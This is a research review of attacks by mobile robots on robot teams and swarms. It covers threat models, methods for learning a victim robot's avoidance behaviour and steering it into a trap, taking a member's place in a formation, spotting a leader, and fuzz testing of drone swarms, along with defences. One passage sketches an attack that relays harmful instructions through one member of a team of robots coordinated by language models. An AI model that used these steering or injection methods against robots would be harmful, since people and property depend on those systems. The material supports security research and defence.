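# Adversarial multi-robot systems: attacks by robots that can move

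## What an attacker gains by being a robot

An adversarial multi-robot system is a group of robots in which at least one works against the others. The attacker may be an outside robot that drives or flies up to its victim, or a team member whose software or hardware someone has altered. It may act on its own or under a person's orders. The term is still uncommon. It appears in a 2023 drone study, but most of the relevant work is found under robot security, swarm robotics or control theory. Much of that work concerns attackers that don't move, such as a hacker at a keyboard or a misleading sign on a wall. This section is about what changes when the attacker can move.

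### Robots, teams and swarms

A robot runs a loop. Its sensors measure the surroundings, a planner turns the measurements and a task into a next move, and motors carry out the move, which changes what the sensors measure next. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots built around large AI models, divides the loop further into perception, planning, a policy that picks the action, a control module that turns the action into feasible motion, and execution, with "middleware" passing messages between the parts. Unlike most office computers, a robot gives an attacker a way to change its behaviour without breaking into it, because changing what its sensors measure changes an input to its plan.

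A robot team is several robots that share a task, often with a leader or a central computer that hands out the work. *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin, 2008) reserves the word "swarm" for large numbers of autonomous robots that have neither. Each member senses and communicates only locally, and the group's behaviour emerges from those local exchanges. Swarm robots can communicate by radio, infrared, coloured lights, sound or touch, by watching one another move, or by leaving marks in the environment for others to find. Losing one member does little damage to the group, but no member sees the whole, and Higgins and colleagues expected this to make abnormal behaviour hard to detect.

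### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. Without one, a success rate means little, because an attack that works nine times in ten for someone who has the victim's source code may never work for a passer-by.

An attacker may want to take control of a robot, damage it, or keep it from finishing its job, and delaying it may be enough. Sargeant (2019), in *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, adds that motivation can change during an attack. For example, an attacker guarding an area may put little effort into attacking a distant swarm but commit everything once it comes close.

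Researchers classify attackers by how much they know, using a scale borrowed from computer security. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model or algorithm in full, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only try inputs and watch the results. Sargeant points out that an attacker can gain partial knowledge by observing how a swarm responds to events around it.

An attacker's access is the set of channels it can touch, and its capability is what it can do through them. Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*, sort attacks by the route they take between a robot's computing side and its physical side. A false command that makes a car brake is a cyber-physical attack. Disturbing a motion sensor so that the navigation software computes the wrong position is a physical-cyber attack, and a robot that misleads another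 by approaching it is usually making this kind of attack too. Ahmadi and colleagues consider attacks that cross between the two sides subtler and harder to diagnose, because defences built for one side generally miss them.

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) gives a full threat model for an attack on a team of robots that plan and communicate through large language models. The external attacker wants to disrupt the team's joint task but can interact with only one member, the "entry robot". The attacker does not know the robots' internal commands or coordinate frames and cannot message the other members. A harmful instruction can reach them only if the entry robot accepts it and relays it.

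An attack by one robot on another also raises the question of who is at fault. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes misuse of a robot's intended abilities from attacks that exploit technical flaws. A robot-on-robot attack can involve both, since the attacking robot may be an unmodified product following a hostile order, while the weakness it exploits is in the target's software.

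### Outside and inside attackers

For robot teams, the most important distinction is whether the team treats the attacker as a member. An outside attacker is a robot that does not belong to the victim's team and has no access to the team's software or messages. It can still share the victim's space, appear on the victim's cameras and make radio noise. An inside attacker is a compromised or substituted member that the other robots still treat as a teammate. Researchers often model the worst case as a "Byzantine" robot, which may behave in any way.

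A robot inside a swarm can reduce the other robots' performance by giving them false information. In *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, 25 simulated robots carried items between two sites and shared directions with each other. When one robot rotated the directions it shared by 90 degrees, the other 24 collected about half as many items. That robot used the correct directions itself and outperformed the others on average.

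Outside attackers can also become insiders. Higgins and colleagues describe capturing a robot, tampering with it and putting it back. Sargeant adds that someone who has studied one captured robot can build any number of imitations, so the hostile group can include more than the stolen robots.

| Attacker | Access | Means | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, close to the victim | Shared space and the victim's sensors | Crowding, blocking, showing a misleading image | The victim turns aside, stops or misreads the scene |
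| Outside, with a transmitter | The radio channel, but not the contents of messages | Jamming | Messages arrive late, by another route or not at all |
| Inside, captured and returned | A member's place, credentials and settings | Altered rules, such as a shorter spacing distance | Neighbours move out of position |
| Inside, imitation or compromised member | Messages that teammates accept | False directions or reports | Teammates travel to the wrong place or abandon the task |

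### From faulty robots to hostile ones

Swarm researchers came to this subject by studying breakdowns. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* recounts that they first assumed swarms tolerated faults by design, because they had many interchangeable members. Work on fault detection weakened that assumption. One team programmed its robots to flash their lights in unison, so a broken robot would stand out by staying dark. This is a sensible test for a dead circuit, but a hostile robot could keep flashing to avoid detection.

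The 2008 technical report by Higgins and colleagues was, as far as they knew, the first attempt to categorise the security challenges of swarms. They included accidental interference as well as deliberate attack. For example, a swarm cleaning up an oil spill might meet a stray robot from another swarm with a different goal, which could change the swarm's behaviour. They also warned that when robots learn what is normal, an intruder can gradually shift what they learn until its own entry no longer looks unusual. Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2009) presented the list in a conference paper, *Survey on Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics*. Their journal article, *Threats to the Swarm*, compared swarms with related technologies to identify the features that existing security mechanisms do not cover.

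*Modelling malicious entities in a robotic swarm* (Sargeant and Tomlinson, 2013) adapts a general model of a swarm to include malicious members. In the version in Sargeant's thesis, the original swarm is one set of robots and the malicious swarm is another. Every robot has a list of attributes, such as position, speed, energy and goal, and the two swarms can interact only through attributes they have in common. For instance, a hostile robot that shares only physical space with its victims can crowd them, while one that also shares their message format can send them false messages. In this model, a defender cannot list all the bad situations in advance, because even ten robots with four yes-or-no attributes each have 16¹⁰ joint states, about 1.1 trillion.

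All of this work came from Royal Holloway, University of London. *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics* (Chen and Ng, 2021), which also has one author from Royal Holloway, classifies swarms by type of robot, communication channel and adversary.

Recent surveys are much larger but contain little about robots that attack other robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and sorts attacks by the victim's capabilities, from perception to the use of tools and memory. Its summary of threats has no category for an attacking robot. Gong and colleagues include a class for multi-robot attacks, which they place in the "supporting ecosystem" around a robot, alongside compromised suppliers and intercepted network traffic. They describe it mainly as failure spreading through a team from one compromised robot, malicious node or false message. Research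 on drone security has a similar focus. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists false GPS signals, insider threats and intrusions that spread from drone to drone. *Secure Physical Layer Communications for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) summarises an earlier review with six classes: attacks on communication, identity, resources, routing, data and machine learning.

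Sorting attacks by the part they damage suits an engineer who has to repair that part, but it splits the evidence on mobile attackers across categories. A drone carrying a deceptive image falls under perception and a drone carrying a jammer falls under communication, and their shared ability to move goes unexamined.

### What movement adds

A fixed attacker has to prepare everything in advance. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) put a printed picture of a fire extinguisher where a real one should have been, and a commercial image-recognition service labelled it a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. An arsonist could deceive a patrolling robot this way, but only at the wall where the picture was placed.

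A network attacker can work from another continent but needs a way into the system. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes one such attack, in which the attacker adds a false obstacle to the robot's cost map, the internal grid that rates how hard each spot is to cross. The robot then plans a path around empty floor. A real machine parked on that spot could cause a similar detour without access to the map.

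Movement lets an attacker choose where and when to attack. Sargeant imagines a swarm spread over both banks of a river, with messages passing from robot to robot across a single bridge. A hostile robot on the bridge could change a message from "target located" to "no target located". On open ground the same robot would achieve little, because the messages would travel around it.

A mobile attacker can also provoke a reaction and learn from it. Colledanchise describes a scenario in which criminals put cardboard boxes in front of a robot carrying medicine home from a pharmacy. Each time the robot plans a new route, they move the boxes to block it, until the robot enters an alley where they can steal it. This is a closed-loop attack, in which each move depends on the victim's last response. People move the boxes in this scenario, but a robot could block the route itself. Ahmadi and colleagues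 model such adaptive opponents as players in a game where neither side sees the other's true state. They look for the defender's strategy with the best chance of success against the attacker's most damaging reply.

An attacking robot can also move within signalling range of its targets. When swarm robots communicate with coloured lights, a hacker in another city can't send them signals, but any machine that can drive up and show the right colour can.

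A jammer that moves can follow a victim that would otherwise escape its radio range. Sargeant notes that a malicious swarm might be built with a higher top speed than the original swarm to keep up with its victims.

Finally, an attacker can use its body to make other robots move. Robots that must keep a minimum distance from their neighbours will back away from an intruder that comes too close. They cannot safely ignore it as they could a forged message, because they might collide with it.

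How much these advantages help depends on the attack. In Sargeant's simulations of jamming, mobility made no noticeable difference. A single robot searched for a target while 10 to 90 others passed directions along, and Sargeant added one to ten jammers, each able to block communication within the robots' normal range for short periods. Fixed or mobile, the jammers barely slowed the search, because messages took another route or the searcher travelled out of the jammed area. Jammers that posed as members of the group between bursts even helped the search by relaying good directions.

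Broadcasting false directions worked far better. One hostile robot wandered at random and broadcast directions that looked better than the true ones, so the searcher followed it instead of finding the target. The average search time rose by at least 240%, and in the worst case by more than 21,000%. The wandering itself limited the harm, because searches tended to end when the hostile robot happened to pass the target with the searcher behind it. In another version, the hostile robots searched for the target themselves, stopped just outside its communication range and broadcast false directions from there, which left searchers trapped beside them. Moving helped these attackers reach a good position, but staying still was more useful once they were there. Sargeant assumed robots too simple for security functions, so these swarms could not verify who sent a message. A swarm with authentication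 should be harder to fool.

### What movement costs

A printed sign needs no power and can hang for months, but an attacking robot has to carry a battery as well as its transmitter, screen or extra computer, and the added weight shortens its trip or slows it down. Higgins and colleagues rank energy as the most important resource limit on small robots, and it applies to hostile ones too. Sargeant suggests that an attacker can get more working time from a battery by removing the rule that sends the robot home before it runs out, although the attacker then loses the robot.

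Speed is a harder limit. Suppose a victim travels at 2 metres per second with a 60-metre lead. An attacker moving at 3 metres per second catches up in one minute, after travelling 180 metres. At 2.2 metres per second it needs five minutes and 660 metres, and at 2 metres per second it never catches up.

A robot that comes close to its target can also be seen. Sargeant distinguishes stealthy attacks, which a swarm or its operators would find difficult to detect, from open ones, and a robot that repeatedly cuts across another's path will struggle to remain stealthy. Unlike a remote hacker, an attacker who uses a robot also risks leaving it with the defenders. If it breaks down or they catch it, they get its hardware, its software and perhaps evidence of who owns it.

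### How one robot pushes another without touching it

The bodily advantage is easiest to see in a standard method of collision avoidance, the artificial potential field. The robot computes a pull toward its goal and adds a push away from each nearby obstacle, then moves in the direction of the sum. The pull may grow with the distance to the goal or stay constant. The usual push is

push = k (1/d − 1/d₀) / d² when d is less than d₀, and 0 otherwise.

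Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d₀ is the distance at which the robot starts to react, and k sets the strength. The formula is the slope of an imaginary hill around the obstacle, with height ½k(1/d − 1/d₀)². The robot in effect rolls down this hill, away from the obstacle.

With k = 1 and d₀ = 2 metres, the push is (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5 at 1 metre and (2 − 0.5)/0.25 = 6 at half a metre, so halving the distance makes it twelve times stronger. Motors cap the response, but up to that cap a short advance by the obstacle produces a large reaction.

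If the robot also has a constant pull of 1 toward its goal and an obstacle stands directly in the way, the pull and push cancel at about 0.84 metres from the obstacle, and the robot halts there. If the obstacle is a wall, the robot stays there until another part of the software finds a way round. If the obstacle is an attacking robot that rolls forward 10 centimetres, the balance point moves back 10 centimetres and the victim retreats with it.

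The formula does not depend on what the obstacle is or why it is approaching. The designer could weaken the push by lowering k or d₀, but the robot would then pass closer to every person, shelf and vehicle it meets. An outside attacker does not know either number at first, but both affect how the victim moves when something comes near, and the attacker can observe that movement.

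## Learning how a robot moves by watching and approaching it

An outside attacker can learn how a robot avoids obstacles by approaching it and measuring its reactions. *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a complete attack based on this idea. The attacking robot poses as an ordinary obstacle, models the victim's reactions, works out where the victim is going, and then steers it to a trap the attacker has chosen, such as a pothole, a cage or a place without radio reception. *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots*, the first author's summary of the work, lists a 2019 conference paper and a 2022 journal version. The latest version adds experiments on real robots.

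### Finding the reaction range

The attacker first watches from a distance and records the victim's position at regular intervals. Two positions give a speed and a direction, and a third gives the acceleration and rate of turn. The recorded positions also show what kind of robot the victim is, because a car-like robot can only turn along smooth curves, while a robot with omnidirectional wheels can change direction abruptly.

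Next, the attacker measures the area in which the victim reacts to obstacles, which Li and colleagues model as a slice of a circle with radius D. The attacker starts far ahead of the victim, moves closer in small steps until the victim changes its heading, and takes the distance at that moment as its estimate of D. It then goes to the victim's side and, staying at distance D, circles toward the front a few degrees at a time until the victim turns again. It repeats this on the other side to complete the slice. The victim's sensors may reach further than D, but the attacker can only use the area in which the victim reacts.

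### Working out the goal

These approaches also reveal the robot's destination. A robot crossing open floor normally drives straight to its goal. If an obstacle forces it off course, it then drives straight to the goal from its new position, so each disturbance gives the attacker another line that passes through the goal.

Suppose a victim starts at (0, 0) and drives along y = 0.5x. The attacker disturbs it, and it then drives from (4, 0) along y = (5/6)(x − 4). The goal is where the two lines cross:

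0.5x = (5/6)(x − 4), which gives x = 10 and y = 5.

Three or more lines rarely meet at a single point when the measurements are noisy, so the attacker uses least squares to choose the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the lines. In simulations by Li and colleagues, three tracks with 30 recorded positions each were enough.

The accuracy of the estimated goal depends heavily on the angle between the tracks. If the attacker misjudges the direction of the second track by about one degree, measuring a slope of 0.80 instead of 0.83, the lines cross near (10.7, 5.3), about 0.75 units from the true goal. If the disturbance had left the victim at (1, 0) instead of (4, 0), the tracks would be almost parallel, and the same error would put the goal near (18, 9). The attacker therefore learns little from a small push, but the victim's operator is more likely to notice a large one.

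The same calculation works for a robot that approaches its goal along a smooth curve, because the attacker can fit a curve to each track instead of a line. A robot that travels through intermediate points would reveal less, since its tracks would meet at the next point rather than at the final destination.

### Modelling the avoidance reaction

The attacker now enters the victim's reaction area at many random positions. Each time, it records the victim's speed, rate of turn, acceleration and heading relative to the goal, along with its own distance and bearing from the victim. One interval later, it records how far the victim moved and how much it turned. It then fits a function that predicts this reaction from the earlier measurements. Li and colleagues use support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance and favours simpler functions. The method tolerates some noise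 and does not need much data.

The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm produces the victim's reactions. In the simulations, the same learning procedure worked on omnidirectional victims that used an artificial potential field and on car-like victims that used the "dynamic window approach", which has no formula for how obstacles push the robot away. A robot using this approach simulates many combinations of speed and turn rate, scores each for progress toward the goal, clearance from obstacles and speed, and carries out the best one.

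An attacker that already had the victim's algorithm could skip this learning. *White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) covers attackers with and without the algorithm, in a setting where one robot disturbs the sensor readings of another that is heading to a goal.

### Steering the victim into the trap

Once it has the model, the attacker faces an optimisation problem. Let pᵥ(k) and pₐ(k) be the positions of the victim and the attacker at step k, let p̂ᵥ(k+1) be the predicted next position of the victim, and let u(k) be the attacker's move. In the "shortest-path" attack, the attacker looks for a number of steps H and a series of moves u(0), …, u(H) that

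minimise Σ ‖p̂ᵥ(k+1) − pᵥ(k)‖, summed over k = 0, …, H,

subject to these conditions:

- ‖u(k)‖ ≤ μ, so the attacker stays within its own speed limit
- ‖pₐ(k) − pᵥ(k)‖ ≥ η, so the robots do not collide
- pₐ(k) lies inside the victim's reaction area
- ‖pᵥ(H) − p_trap‖ ≤ δ, so the victim ends up close enough to the trap.

The attacker wants the shortest path that takes the victim to the trap without a collision. It can't solve for this path directly, because the learned model predicts a reaction from a position but can't be inverted to find the position that would cause a desired reaction. Li and colleagues therefore have the attacker sample many possible positions at each step and predict the victim's response to each. The attacker discards positions that would not bring the victim closer to the trap and picks the best remaining one. It then observes where the victim went before choosing again,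 which makes this a closed-loop attack.

If the trap is beside the victim's route, the attacker waits until the victim reaches the point on the route nearest the trap, then appears on the opposite side of the route so that the victim turns toward the trap when it turns away from the attacker. The attacker could not sustain a cruder attack, in which it predicted the victim's next move and kept pushing the victim to the right. Li and colleagues blame poorly chosen positions and accumulated prediction errors.

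For car-like victims, the group proved that the method works for traps in a large area but not everywhere, because such a robot can't turn tightly. If the trap is to the side of the route, the victim's path exceeds the straight-line distance to the trap by at most 0.93 times the victim's widest turning radius. The attacker can drive an omnidirectional robot anywhere, but has to be more agile to stay in the right place.

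An obstacle that constantly hovers nearby might set off an alarm or make the victim change its behaviour. The "hands-off" attack therefore minimises the number of steps in which the attacker moves. A robot takes time to get round even a stationary obstacle, so the attacker can stand still as long as the victim continues to approach the trap. Li and colleagues prove that this attack takes at most twice as many steps as the shortest-path attack and that the attacker moves in at most half of them. In simulations with a car-like victim, it moved far less than that:

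| Trap position | Attack | Total steps | Steps in which the attacker moved | Victim's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 12) | Shortest-path | 89 | Continuous | 5.52 m |
| (5, 12) | Hands-off | 169 | 20 | 6.56 m |
| (−10, 15) | Shortest-path | 296 | Continuous | 18.35 m |
| (−10, 15) | Hands-off | 509 | 78 | 20.43 m |

### Tests on real robots

The experiments with real robots took place in a 5-by-3-metre arena, using omnidirectional robots about 18 centimetres wide. The attacker's top speed was about 0.43 metres per second, twice the victim's. The attacker collected 200 records of the victim's reactions and used them to estimate a reaction range of 73 centimetres (the true value was 65) and the position of the goal, with an error of about 8 centimetres. The learned model had a directional accuracy of 91%.

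Li and colleagues then added two stationary obstacles and ran the attacks. Both attacks trapped the victim, bringing it within about 22 centimetres of a chosen point. In the shortest-path attack, the victim travelled 1.48 metres, compared with a straight-line distance of 1.22 metres, and the group attributes most of the difference to the obstacles. In the hands-off attack, the attacker moved in 507 of 1,164 steps, or 44%. This is within the proven limit but about three times the share in the simulations, so the attack was much less discreet in practice.

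These experiments show that the method works on physical machines, but the attacker did not have to find or follow its victim with its own sensors. Cameras on the laboratory ceiling tracked both robots by code patterns on their tops. The paper describes one run of each attack in detail, but it gives no success rate over repeated trials and tests no defence.

### What the attack assumes

An earlier version, *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019), stated the conditions more strictly. The attacker had to be faster than the victim and observe it without noise. The victim had to follow a continuous path with a limited number of sharp corners and have no way to detect the attack. The paper's only experiments were simulations.

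The later version allows for random measurement errors that follow a bell curve, instead of assuming noise-free sensing. It still assumes that the victim reacts only to nearby obstacles and always reacts the same way to the same situation. A victim that predicts how obstacles will move is harder to model, because the attacker must also record its own recent movements and search through more possibilities. Li and colleagues expect the attack to work on such robots with more computation, but they did not test this.

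The fixed rule is probably the weakest of these assumptions. A robot that varied its avoidance distance from trip to trip, or learned during the journey, would make the attacker's records less useful. The attacker also needs time to collect these records, so a delivery robot that passes once may reach its destination before the attacker has learned enough. A patrol robot that repeats its route every night gives the attacker many chances to observe it.

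### Taking a robot's place in a formation

*Sneak Attack against Mobile Robotic Networks under Formation Control* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) extends the same group's method from single robots to teams. An outside robot learns how a formation works, pushes one member out and takes its place, becoming an inside attacker without capturing or hacking anything.

Robots in a formation hold a shape by correcting their positions relative to certain neighbours. In one common method, the velocity of robot i along each axis is

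velocity of i = Σ aᵢⱼ (zⱼ − zᵢ − hᵢⱼ), summed over the neighbours j that it follows.

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are positions, hᵢⱼ is the intended offset between the two robots, and aᵢⱼ is the strength of the response. If a robot should stay 2 metres behind the one in front but is 3 metres behind, a strength of 0.5 per second makes it move forward at 0.5 metres per second. An attacker who observes both the 1-metre error and the resulting speed can work out the strength. A leader has no neighbours to follow and moves at its own constant velocity, and the rest of the team follows it.

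The attack has four stages:

1. **Observing convergence.** The attacker records the robots as they move into formation. Their corrections at this stage contain most of the information about who follows whom.
2. **Observing the steady formation.** Once the shape has settled, the attacker measures the common speed and the intended offsets. It then goes back to the earlier recordings and estimates the strength of each link by least squares. Because it sees only part of the team, it does this only for robots near the centre of its view, whose neighbours it can also see.
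3. **Provoking one robot.** The attacker approaches a member to learn its avoidance reaction, as in the trap attack. It also pushes the robot sideways until a follower stops moving as predicted. This shows that the link has broken, and the distance between the two gives the range within which members interact. The attacker can then rule out links between robots that are further apart.
4. **Taking its place.** The attacker picks a victim that many robots follow but that follows few others. It pushes the victim out of range of the robots that guide it, then moves to a position closer to the followers. When they accept it as their neighbour, it moves into the victim's assigned place.

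Li and colleagues simulated this with 17 robots. The formation moved at 0.2 metres per second, and the attacker could reach 1 metre per second. Members of the formation interacted within 7 metres but avoided obstacles only within 2 metres. The attacker chose a robot that followed one neighbour and had three followers. It pushed this robot out of range, and the three followers then accepted the attacker in its place.

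The model needed little data to learn. With 25 recorded reactions, it had a directional accuracy of 93% on new cases, and with 200 it reached 97%. Estimates of the links were less accurate when the robots used a more complex, nonlinear control law, but they were still good enough for the attack. Knowing the interaction range reduced the errors considerably.

All of this was in simulation, and the last stage depends on a rule that Li and colleagues built into the team. A follower accepts a newcomer if the follower has lost its link to the original neighbour and, for a set time, the newcomer has been within range and closer to the assigned position than the original. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for robots that coordinate purely through their sensors and so can't check identities by radio. A team that authenticates its members would not accept a newcomer based on position alone.

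### Designing formations that resist replacement

Some members are easier to replace than others because of where their followers are. Suppose a robot at (0, 0) has two followers at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), each about 2.24 metres away. An attacker at (−0.5, 0) is about 1.80 metres from both, so it can look like the better neighbour to each of them. If the followers surround the robot, no such position exists, because moving closer to one follower means moving farther from another.

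According to Li and colleagues, if the victim is a corner of a convex polygon (one without inward dents) that covers the victim and all its followers, there is always a position closer to every follower than the victim is. If the formation does not have this shape, the attacker may be able to create it by pushing a robot that the victim follows. The victim then moves too, even though the attacker has not approached it.

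In 2025, the group turned to defence with *Securing Mobile Robotic Networks Against Replacement Attack* (Li, He and colleagues). The attacker is stronger here because it also jams the victim's radio and broadcasts false messages under the victim's identity. It still has to stay close to the victim, because if it broadcast from elsewhere, the other robots' sensors would find nothing at the reported position and the team would ignore the messages. When the attacker is close, the other robots detect two objects but can't identify the real member.

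The defence checks the shape of the formation, which the attacker can't forge by radio. It uses the "convex neighbor polygon", which describes how a robot and its neighbours are arranged. Li and colleagues work out when an attacker could defeat the check by pushing other members, given the links between the robots and the strength of the disturbance. A designer can use these conditions before the mission to choose links that reduce the attacker's influence. In the main version, a base station handles the team's communication, but Li and colleagues also discuss teams whose members communicate directly. Simulations support the method, but it has not yet been tested on real robots as the trap attack was.

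This defence may add little hardware because it uses sensors that the robots already need to avoid obstacles. However, it probably restricts the choice of links. A designer might otherwise choose links that make the formation settle quickly or survive a lost connection, and the most secure arrangement may be worse at both. The defence also works only until a hostile robot replaces a member. After that, the team needs other methods to limit the damage.

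### Identifying the leader from its motion

The leader is an obvious target, because it may be the only member that knows the route. Li and colleagues show that an observer can find it without intercepting any messages. While the formation is taking shape, the followers speed up, slow down and turn to correct their positions, but the leader keeps a constant velocity. The attacker adds up the changes in each robot's velocity and picks the robot with the smallest total:

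Sᵢ = Σ ‖[zᵢ(k+1) − zᵢ(k)] − [zᵢ(k) − zᵢ(k−1)]‖.

For example, a leader observed once a second at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres moves 0.2 metres each time, so its total is zero. A follower observed at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres moves 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2 metres. These distances change by 0.2 and then 0.1 metres, so its total is 0.3.

This test works only if the leader is in view and moves steadily, because a leader that turns or brakes for obstacles increases its total. Once the formation has settled, all members move at the same velocity and the difference disappears. An attacker that arrives late could restore the difference by disturbing the formation. Li and colleagues describe using the same tactic to learn the links between robots.

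### Hiding the leader

Encryption doesn't help against this kind of inference because the information is in the movement itself, so the team has to move differently. In *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2020) alternated between training a neural network to identify the leader from the robots' trajectories and adjusting the flocking controller's settings to make the network fail while keeping the flock together.

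In *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-designed controller with one that the robots learned. Training rewarded the team for completing its task and for moving so that the leader resembled its followers. This hid the leader better than tuning a conventional controller. Human observers were less accurate than the neural network at picking out the leader.

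Hiding the leader could reduce performance in two ways. The leader can imitate its followers' corrections, which makes its route less direct, or the followers can correct their positions more gently, which leaves the formation out of shape for longer. Zheng and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect such a trade-off, but found settings that kept flocking performance high while making the leader harder to identify. Both teams measured privacy against observers that only watch. An attacking robot could also approach each member in turn and see whose detour the rest of the team follows, which would reveal the leader even if it moves like its followers.

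## Disrupting a swarm by moving near it

An attacker that only wants a mission to fail needs less control over where the robots go than one that wants to lure a robot into a trap or take its place in a formation. A single drone flying near a swarm can make the members hit a wall, collide with each other or get stuck, without touching them or accessing their software. The drone adds another demand to those each member is already balancing, such as reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles and keeping its place.

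### How an extra push turns a drone toward an obstacle

Suppose a drone with a potential-field controller is flying east to its goal. In coordinates (east, north), the goal pulls it with a force of (1, 0), and an obstacle to the north pushes it with (0, −0.6). The total is

(1, 0) + (0, −0.6) = (1, −0.6),

so the drone flies about 31 degrees south of east, away from the obstacle. An attacker now approaches from the south and pushes with (0, 1.0):

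(1, 0) + (0, −0.6) + (0, 1.0) = (1, 0.4).

The drone turns to about 22 degrees north of east, toward the obstacle, even though its sensors have detected both objects correctly. It does this because the controller only adds the pushes up, so a strong push can outweigh the one that was keeping the drone safe.

The attacker only has to be slightly closer than the obstacle. With the push formula and settings used earlier (k = 1 and d₀ = 2 metres), an obstacle about 0.96 metres away and an attacker about 0.84 metres away produce these forces.

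The drone may still avoid a crash after changing direction. As it drifts north, the obstacle's push grows and the attacker's shrinks, until the two pushes balance at a point about 0.9 metres from both the obstacle and the attacker. The drone can pass between them if the attacker stays still, but if the attacker keeps advancing, the balance point moves toward the obstacle at half the attacker's speed and the gap closes. The drone has even less room if the obstacle is also moving or if its own momentum carries it past the balance point.

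Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022), in *SwarmFlawFinder*, produced a crash of this kind in a simulated delivery. Four drones used Adaptive Swarm, an open-source potential-field algorithm, to carry an object on strings. Without interference, the trip took about 189 time steps, and the team could avoid a moving obstacle. When an attack drone flew between the leader and one of the followers, the combined forces on the leader steered it toward the obstacle, and the leader crashed. The group repeated the attack with real drones in a laboratory. Because strings connected the four drones, the leader's crash brought all of them down.

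### Four ways to interfere

Jung and colleagues built a tool, also called SwarmFlawFinder, to find such failures automatically. It simulates one or more outside attackers that know the swarm's algorithm and mission. They start with knowledge that the attacker in the trap attack had to gather by approaching its victim. They avoid ramming because it is conspicuous and destroys a drone they could reuse. The study leaves out jamming, false GPS signals and forged messages.

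In each test, an attack drone starts outside the victims' sensing range, flies to the swarm and follows one of four strategies:

- Pushing back: it approaches a drone from the front and pushes it against its direction of flight, which usually delays the swarm.
- Chasing: it follows a drone closely and makes it speed up, so that the drone has more trouble avoiding other objects.
- Dividing: it flies between two drones to split the swarm into smaller or sparser groups.
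- Herding: it pushes drones at the edge of the swarm to change the whole group's direction or size.

A mission counts as failed if it takes about twice its usual time or if a swarm member hits an obstacle or another member. Collisions with the attack drone do not count, and the attacker is not allowed to simply block the destination.

### Measuring the attacker's influence

SwarmFlawFinder uses fuzz testing, which runs a system on many varied inputs to find failures. Ordinary fuzzers record which parts of a program have run and favour inputs that reach new parts. This works poorly for robots, because a control loop runs almost the same code whether the drone is cruising or about to hit a wall. Comparing flight paths also works poorly, because two runs of the same test can differ by chance.

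Jung and colleagues instead measure how much each object affects each drone, which they call the "degree of causal contribution". The tool runs the mission once with everything present. It then reruns the mission with one object removed, which may be the attack drone, an obstacle or another member of the swarm, and does this for every object in turn. At each time step, it measures how far a drone is from its position in the original run. If Δᵢ is this distance when object i is missing, then

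contribution of i = Δᵢ / Σ Δⱼ, summed over all objects j.

For example, suppose removing the attacker changes the leader's position by 0.6 metres, removing the obstacle changes it by 0.3 metres and removing a follower changes it by 0.1 metres. Their contributions are then 60%, 30% and 10%.

The tool compares how these percentages change during the mission with the patterns from earlier tests. If the pattern is new, the next test moves the attacker's starting point slightly, to explore similar situations. If the pattern resembles an earlier one, the tool moves the starting point much further and changes the attacker's strategy. To decide how similar two patterns must be, the group ran an identical test 100 times for each algorithm and used the lowest similarity score as the threshold.

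The measure has limitations. If every change in the example were ten times smaller, the percentages would be the same, even though the attacker would hardly be affecting the leader. And if either of two objects alone would have made a drone turn, removing only one may change little, so both appear unimportant. Jung and colleagues describe the measure as an approximation of the swarm's behaviour.

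A drone's record of what influenced its movement can still help explain a failure. In one test, an attack drone pushed the leader backwards into a follower, which then hit a wall. The leader's record showed no contribution from the other members even when they were very close, which suggested that the leader was not reacting to them. The source code confirmed this. The swarm's developers had assumed that the leader would always fly ahead of the others and had given it no rule for avoiding them.

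### What the tests found

The group tested four algorithms for 24 hours each:

| Algorithm | Task | Drones | Failed runs | Distinct flaws | Root causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Flying in formation to a destination | 4 | 1,554 | 20 | 6 |
| SocraticSwarm | Coordinated search | 8 | 755 | 8 | 4 |
| Sciadro | Searching for scattered targets | 10 | 287 | 6 | 2 |
| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 | 2,088 | 8 | 3 |

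The developers acknowledged all 42 flaws, of which 28 led to crashes and 14 to missions that stalled or ran far too slowly. A "flaw" here is a distinct way for the mission to fail, and the 42 flaws come from 15 underlying problems that a developer would have to repair.

Some of the root causes were simple omissions. Pietro's algorithm chose a detour around an obstacle without checking whether the detour was clear. In one test, the attacker pushed two drones into a corner, and they collided when both tried to escape to the same spot. SocraticSwarm assigned search tasks through a bidding process that still included crashed drones, so the swarm could wait forever for a crashed drone to finish its task.

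Other problems came from rules that normally work. Adaptive Swarm measures its progress by the average position of its members. An attacker chased one follower, which then blocked another behind a wall. The remaining drones kept moving, so the average moved forward, and the leader flew on until the whole team was stuck. Jung and colleagues reproduced this failure with real drones, along with the crash into the moving obstacle and the crash in which the leader pushed a follower into a wall. All three involved Adaptive Swarm, so the flaws in the other algorithms were shown only in simulation.

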